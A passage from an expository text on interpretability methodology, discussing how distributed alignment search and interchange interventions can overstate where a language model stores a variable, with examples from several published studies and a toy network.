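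### Testing on new prompts

Held-out pairs usually come from the same template as the training pairs, so they can't reveal a mistake built into the template. In Mueller and colleagues' first map of the carry, for example, a subspace for the tens digit would have passed on any number of held-out pairs of the same kind.

To replicate a finding, the researcher keeps the site, the subspace and the scoring rule fixed and tests them on prompts from a different template or with another range of values. Searching the map again for the best site would reintroduce the selection bias. The researcher must also judge which changes to the prompts should leave the variable in place. If the score falls, the original finding may have been false, or the network may represent the variable differently in the new prompts. Prakash and colleagues found such a difference in their belief stories, where the network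 represented the same pointer along different directions in two sets of texts.

### Best scores and averages in published searches

*Interpretability at Scale* reports the best of three seeds for each cell of its Alpaca map. This is reasonable for asking whether a good subspace exists, since some runs get stuck. With 1,000 test pairs and a true IIA of 0.86, picking the best of three equally good subspaces would inflate the score by only about 0.01, even if the researchers used the test pairs to pick. Choosing the best cell of the map adds more bias, but the large test set limits that too.

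Mueller and colleagues report both the best layer's score and the average over layers, and these can rank methods differently. For the answer letter in Gemma-2 2B, exchanging whole vectors scores slightly higher than DAS at the best layer (100% against 97%) but much lower on average (61% against 95%).

Averaging over layers avoids the bias from choosing a layer and reduces the effect of luck at any one of them. However, the average depends on how many layers a method works in, so a variable that the network holds in only three layers will have a low average even if DAS finds it perfectly there. Some selection bias also remains, because the benchmark uses the better of two token positions at each layer. With 200 pairs and two equally good, independent positions, this would add about 0.02 to each layer's score, and averaging wouldn't remove it.

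### Large effects in a structured pattern

The best results in the Alpaca heat map are far too strong to be luck. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of each score is at most about 0.016. If a million independent sites all had a true IIA of 0.50, the best would score only about 0.58 on average, whereas the two boundary hypotheses reach 0.90 and 0.86. At layer 10 and position 75, replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.53.

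*Interpretability at Scale* also cites as evidence that only the two boundary hypotheses produce maps with a clear diagonal. A map's shape is weaker evidence than the size of its values, because neighbouring cells are correlated, so a chance fluctuation can fill a whole patch. Shape counts for more when the researcher can predict the pattern beforehand, such as low values at a control token before the price. The map also looks similar on new prompts, which is stronger evidence still, because luck with the original test pairs couldn't have produced that similarity.

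Together, these results rule out sampling noise as the explanation for the main Alpaca finding. They don't rule it out for weak effects, for searches that use only a few dozen test pairs, or for small differences between cells, such as whether layer 10 is better than layer 15.

A large effect can also be real without supporting the hypothesis. The researchers reject the mid-point and interval hypotheses, whose highest scores are 0.70 and 0.72. Both scores are more than six standard errors above the random-rotation floor of about 0.60, so all four hypotheses would have passed a correction for multiple tests. The researchers instead distinguish between them by the size and pattern of the effects.

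*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives another example where significance isn't enough. The researchers trained probes to detect positive reviews from the activations of a trained BERT, using 1,000 sentences. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. The researchers then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained network gave significantly better results than the random ones. The words alone provide enough information for a fairly good probe, and some of that information survives random layers. For probes that detected grammatical word classes, only the middle layers gave significantly better results than their random counterparts.

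Collecting more sentences wouldn't change this, because the probes do work above chance. It would be wrong, though, to credit their success to the network's training. DAS can also create an effect by training a subspace. In a LLaMA model with random weights, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69 at some tokens, close to the 0.66 achieved by always giving the most frequent answer.

### Choices that the number of tests leaves out

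The corrections described so far count only the searches a researcher ran. But even a researcher who runs one search has to choose the metric, input pairs, layers and way of naming positions. Someone else could make different choices for equally good reasons and find a different location.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured this for circuit discovery in GPT-2 small. The task was to name the recipient at the end of a sentence. If Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink, for example, the correct next word is "Mary". Before the main experiment, Mahale fixed a grid of analysis choices from published software, including the search method, the metric, the way of disabling components and the sample of prompts. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how large the circuit was.

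Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the combinations, placed the behaviour in a large circuit in the early layers, while the second most common, from 28%, placed it in a small circuit in the late layers.

Some of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and classified them only by whether they were mainly in early, middle or late layers, the disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same sizes. The searches therefore found some information about location, but less than a reader would infer from a single published circuit.

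Fixing the sample of prompts lowered the 73% disagreement by only 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the metric lowered it by 14. A confidence interval based on resampled prompts could therefore be very narrow and still leave out most of the uncertainty about where the behaviour is located.

The study covers one small model and one task, and it didn't test DAS. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and the failure rate varied widely between metrics, so the exact percentages depend on which combinations succeeded. The general problem probably applies to location searches too, because IIA and ODDS can favour different cells, and choosing different input pairs removed the apparent carry from Mueller and colleagues' map.

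Fixing the analysis choices before looking at the results prevents a researcher from picking the most attractive analysis, but another researcher might have fixed different choices. Running a small grid of analyses can test how much the choices matter. For example, two sets of pairs, two ways of naming positions, three values of k and two metrics give 24 maps. These require only 12 sweeps if the researcher saves the output probabilities, because changing the metric then needs no new training. If the best site falls in the same few layers on nearly all the maps, the location doesn't depend much on these choices. If it moves from early to late layers when the metric changes, a very small p-value on one map is poor evidence for either location.

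## Whether a high score shows that the variable is there

Scoring the chosen site on new pairs removes the luck involved in picking the best of many cells, but another error would remain even with unlimited pairs. DAS trains a subspace to make the output change as the causal model predicts, and it may succeed at a site that the network doesn't normally use for the variable. HyperDAS, for example, sometimes wrote a city's country into tokens that can't normally contain any information about the city.

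### How an exchange can create an effect

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the problem with a tiny network, which the following example adapts. Let x be 1 for "on" and −1 for "off", and let a site have two coordinates, a and b. Coordinate a always equals x, but nothing later in the network reads it. Coordinate b can affect the output, but it is 0 for every input. The variable reaches the output by a route that bypasses the site, and the network outputs "on" if

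s = x + 2b

is above zero. Now take "off" as the base and "on" as the source, so that the site holds (−1, 0) in the base and (1, 0) in the source.

| What we exchange | Site after the exchange | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a only | (1, 0) | −1 | off |
| b only | (−1, 0) | −1 | off |
| The whole vector | (1, 0) | −1 | off |
| The diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 | on |

The source exceeds the base by √2 along the diagonal, so the last exchange adds 1 to each coordinate. This flips the answer by setting b to 1, a value it never has in a normal run. The exchange works equally well from "on" to "off". A search with k = 1 could therefore reach an IIA of 100% on any number of test pairs, at a site that plays no part in the network's answer.

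Makelov and colleagues call a direction like a "causally disconnected" and one like b "dormant". They looked for such a pair in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to Mary. The variable was whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The source prompt differed only in the order of the two names in that clause. The correct answer to both prompts is "Mary", but exchanging the variable should produce "John".

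They trained a single direction at the last token, once in the residual stream after layer 8 and once inside layer 8's feed-forward network. Earlier work had found that this network contributes little to the task. A matrix compresses the network's 3,072 hidden activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on anything later.

The first column of results shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name the exchange removed, as an average percentage. At 100% the preference is gone, and at 200% it is fully reversed.

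| What the researchers exchanged | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, whole vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward network, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

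In the feed-forward network, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and exchanging everything slightly strengthened the original answer. In the residual stream, all three exchanges had similar effects. Every part of the residual stream can affect at least one later component, so the researchers counted a part as disconnected if three important attention heads couldn't read it.

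They also replaced the feed-forward network's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is good evidence that such a direction can exist even if training did not store the variable there.

They recommend searching the residual stream, because everything computed at a token position passes through it. But it is a bottleneck only for that position, so a variable can bypass one token by passing through another. An old copy of the variable that attention no longer reads could have the same role as a in the example. DAS might then steer the output from the old position even though the network has stopped using the copy.

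### The reply, and what is still in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions are facts about distributed representations, which interpretability methods should be able to discover. The directions along which activations vary across inputs need not match the directions that affect later layers, so even a genuine representation will usually have a part that has no effect on those layers.

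They support this with Makelov and colleagues' original network, which has three hidden units and computes 2b + c, where c carries the input to the output. The direction along c is clearly genuine. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, exchanging the value along this direction gives an output of 5. Removing the direction's disconnected part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and exchanging the value along that vector moves the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the intended change. The test would therefore reject a direction that both sides accept.

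This result depends on the vector's length. An exchange along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would increase the loss, but in this network it removes the loss, and the output is 5. But the misleading direction also passes after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction. The toy network therefore can't show that the test separates genuine directions from misleading ones. This supports the doubts about the test raised in the reply, though not through the calculation given there.

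Their objections to the experiments are more practical. They read an IIA of 4% as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They also point out that this measure of preference, like ODDS, can change a lot without any answer changing. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half the preference is gone but the answer is the same. In Makelov and colleagues' experiment, though, the odds in favour of the correct name are normally about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that preference lowers them to about 6 to 1, a large effect for one component even though few answers change.

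Makelov and colleagues also found misleading directions for factual recall, such as one that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The reply's criticism is stronger here because the researchers trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so it only had to produce one particular answer.

The two groups largely agree about where GPT-2 stores the order of the names. Wu and colleagues trained one direction at each layer for each of the last five tokens. IIA in the residual stream at the last token was 0.11 after layer 7, 0.70 after layer 8 and 0.44 after layer 9. It never exceeded 0.04 inside the feed-forward networks, and it was close to zero at the other tokens.

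Makelov and colleagues disagree with Wu and colleagues about how to interpret a site where exchanging a trained subspace changes the output but exchanging the whole vector doesn't. Makelov and colleagues doubt that such a site takes part in the computation. They concede that it could hold two real representations that normally cancel, but consider this unlikely, partly because random weights give the same result. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of hidden causal structure. When they looked for the correct name itself, DAS reached an IIA of 13% at one set of attention outputs where exchanging the whole vector scored 0%, and they describe this as a new alignment.

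The more cautious reading seems right for claims about where the network normally stores a variable, because the diagonal direction in the example would satisfy the looser reading. The disagreement matters less to someone who only wants to control the output.

### Networks with planted pathways

The GPT-2 experiment doesn't show whether DAS would use a dormant pathway to reach a high score when a genuine representation is also available. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting dormant pathways in four language models. These pathways are inactive on every prompt in the test set, so they don't change the models' normal answers. They activate only when an intervention pushes a later layer's input beyond its usual range. Liu and Chen then disabled the pathways to measure how much of each successful exchange depended on them.

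All interventions were in the residual stream. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", and the other was to choose "is" or "are" after a singular or plural subject. The table gives the share of DAS's successes in which planted pathways supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers. It covers the three types of pathway that push individual neurons outside their normal range.

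| Model | He or she | Is or are |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

DAS often selected the planted pathway even though a genuine one existed. Liu and Chen also ran DAS without access to the site's 32 main directions of variation or the direction it had found in the unmodified model. It still succeeded on 8–26% of examples in the pronoun task, mostly through planted pathways. This restricted search resembles a search at a site without the variable.

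The researchers designed these pathways to be easy to trigger, so the results don't show how common such pathways are in unmodified models. To estimate that, they restricted later neurons to the values they take in normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of ordinary DAS's successes relied heavily on activity outside the normal range. This is reassuring, but the check misses most pathways of one kind. It caught 80–94% of successes through planted pathways when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of their values was unusual. It also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it can't detect a pathway through attention or another position.

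The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the largest direction of variation and from the direction it had found before, 49 of its 154 successes on "is or are" relied on unusual later activity. All 49 came from the last token at layer 20, where exchanging the whole vector produced no such cases.

An unusual exchanged vector, such as (0, 1) in the example, is not enough to reveal the problem, because unusual vectors are common even when nothing is wrong. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple reason in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If normal activations fill a circle of radius r, taking one coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the other from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle. They also found that Boundless DAS produces unusual vectors in the Alpaca task. Many such changes are harmless because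 later layers ignore them.

Distance from normal activations is a poor test of whether a success is genuine. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen found that successes through planted pathways tended to be closer to normal activations than genuine successes were, by two common measures.

Changing the training objective worked better. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised DAS for causing unusual activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied mainly on the planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the genuine subspace, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied mainly on the planted pathways. The penalty therefore helps DAS choose the right subspace at a site that has one, but a success still doesn't show that the site has one.

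### Random rotations and random networks

*Interpretability at Scale* used two controls to check that the Alpaca scores measured something specific to the model. One control, the random rotation, lowered IIA from 0.83 to 0.53 at one of the best sites, so neither the balance of "yes" and "no" answers nor exchanging an arbitrary subspace there is enough to produce the high score.

The control doesn't rule out the possibility that training created the effect. In the two-coordinate example, a random direction would usually do worse than the diagonal, even though both are at a site the network doesn't use.

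The other control was the LLaMA model with random weights. Its best first-layer subspaces scored 69%, about the same as always giving the most frequent answer (66%). These subspaces raised the probability of "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them. The researchers could also train subspaces that made the network output "dog" or "give". Training with DAS could evidently push the network towards chosen words even though the network had never learned the task.

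Those subspaces scored 0% on every robustness check, including new price limits and added sentences, and in a second random network. Alpaca's subspaces had a highest IIA of at least 0.83 on the corresponding checks. Alpaca's results are therefore unlikely to be just what gradient descent can extract from any network of that size.

The control is less informative about individual sites, because it covers only the first layer and Alpaca's clearest results are in much higher layers. It also can't rule out dormant pathways that exist only in a trained network. A control for location would involve training subspaces at the same layers and positions in the random network and comparing the two maps cell by cell.

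### When the map can fit every layer

DAS can exchange only directions in the original space, which limits what training can do. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed that limit by replacing the rotation with a flexible reversible function. They exchanged some of the resulting coordinates, then applied the inverse function to return to the network's activations.

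They prove that, with no restriction on the function, any causal model that solves a task can match any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, some activation can produce each possible output;
- the network has enough room to arrange the causal model's variables in the right order.

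In the proof, a layer's activations identify the input exactly, so a sufficiently flexible function can recover whatever information the causal model uses. It can then set the activations so that the remaining layers produce the predicted answer. The function thus performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

Flexible maps can remove the differences between layers that a location search relies on. Sutter and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to detect when two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the equality of each pair dropped substantially in the third layer, but with flexible maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in an untrained network, the most flexible maps reached an IIA of more than 80% at the first layer.

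The results were similar for Pythia language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another. Flexible maps achieved near-perfect IIA in the middle layer of networks with random weights. They also fitted trained models too small to have learned the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only late in training, roughly following the model's own improvement.

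A flexible map can therefore give high scores at almost every site in the heat map. The scores then measure what information each layer contains and what changing its activations could make the network do, rather than how the network normally uses them. Using the same type of map, k and training procedure at every site makes the comparison fairer, but only if the map is restricted enough that some sites score low.

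The theorem treats each layer as a single vector, so it doesn't imply that all token positions are equivalent. Even an unlimited map can't recover a word from the vector at an earlier token, or affect the next token by changing a top-layer vector at an earlier position.

Restricting the map to be linear can also make the search miss a variable. A low DAS score at a given position and layer means that training found no suitable linear subspace there, but the network may still represent the variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be. Testing on new inputs helps somewhat. When the training and test sentences used different names, the flexible maps scored poorly, which suggests that they had fitted particular names instead of finding a general variable.

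### A score that combines different inputs

A site with an IIA of 0.8 might work moderately well for all inputs, or perfectly for some and badly for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples* by connecting two inputs if exchanging the variable between them gives the predicted output in both directions. They then look for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.

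One test used a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute (A and B) or C, where A, B and C are each true half the time. The researchers looked for the final answer at layer 7, position 77, where IIA was about 0.78. Exchanges worked when both inputs had the same value for "A and B" but usually failed when the values differed.

The explanation is that the site holds C, not the final answer. When "A and B" is false, the answer is simply C, so exchanging C looks like exchanging the answer. If the source has "A and B" true and C false, its answer is true, but exchanging C brings in "false". With random pairs, a site that held only C would score 81% for the final answer:

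½ + ½ × (0.75² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.81

The first half comes from sources where C is true, for which the exchange always works. When C is false, it works only if "A and B" has the same value in both inputs. The predicted 81% is close to the measured 78%, and a separate search also found C at this site. A heat map for the final answer would therefore show a fairly high score at a site where the network holds only one of the variables used to compute that answer.

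As with ordinary IIA, the input pairs for this method need to be chosen carefully. In the group where "A and B" is true, every answer is true, so an exchange that did nothing would also pass. The same problem affects the paper's experiment on the languages of cities in Llama-3.1-8B. Overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% within the English-speaking cities and within the Spanish-speaking ones. Exchanging the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so the high scores are little evidence that the subspace holds the language.

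The split is more informative for lists of ten items in Gemma-2 2B. Exchanging an item's place worked mostly for the first three places and the last, which confirms the pattern Gur-Arieh and colleagues found. Pairs within this group can have different places, so an intervention that changes nothing wouldn't be enough to pass. A classifier using the model's internal features identified new inputs on which IIA reached 98%. Testing on new inputs guards against picking the group only because its exchanges happened to succeed.

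Two sites with the same average IIA may therefore work for different inputs. Grouping the inputs separately at each site can reveal this.

### Tests that help to establish a location

**Testing on new prompts** is good at exposing subspaces that fit particular examples, as it did in the random LLaMA model and with Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps. It is less good at exposing dormant directions, because a dormant direction can work on every new prompt that has the same disconnected difference. Makelov and colleagues' feed-forward direction had its 46.7% effect in a test on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

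Testing whether a subspace transfers may still reveal some of these cases. In small artificial networks, Grant and colleagues found that subspaces producing more unusual activations transferred less well to a new set of classes. That relationship might not hold in language models.

Trying a subspace at another site can test whether a band of high-scoring cells reflects one persistent representation. But a misleading subspace could also pass this test, because a disconnected direction and a dormant one could both persist from layer to layer. The researcher should therefore also check whether later components normally read the directions.

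Makelov and colleagues did this for the residual stream. They calculated which direction would most strongly shift the attention of three attention heads known to select the name. Its cosine similarity with the direction DAS had learned was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Exchanging the activation's component along the calculated direction removed 111.5% of the model's preference. They also found that the heads known to supply the order of the names write to the learned direction. This is much stronger evidence for the location than IIA alone, because it connects the subspace to components that the model normally uses before and after that point.

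**Agreement with full-vector patching** tests whether the site has the expected effect when its activations come entirely from a real run. The base and source should differ only in the variable, as they did in the GPT-2 experiment. Otherwise, patching the whole vector may also change another variable, and the test may fail at a site where DAS has correctly separated the two.

Even with such pairs, disagreement does not prove that the variable is absent. The variable may have copies at other tokens, or two of its effects may cancel, as with the order markers in the belief stories. If neither explains why only the trained subspace works, the researcher has found a way to steer the output, but not good evidence that the network stores the variable there.
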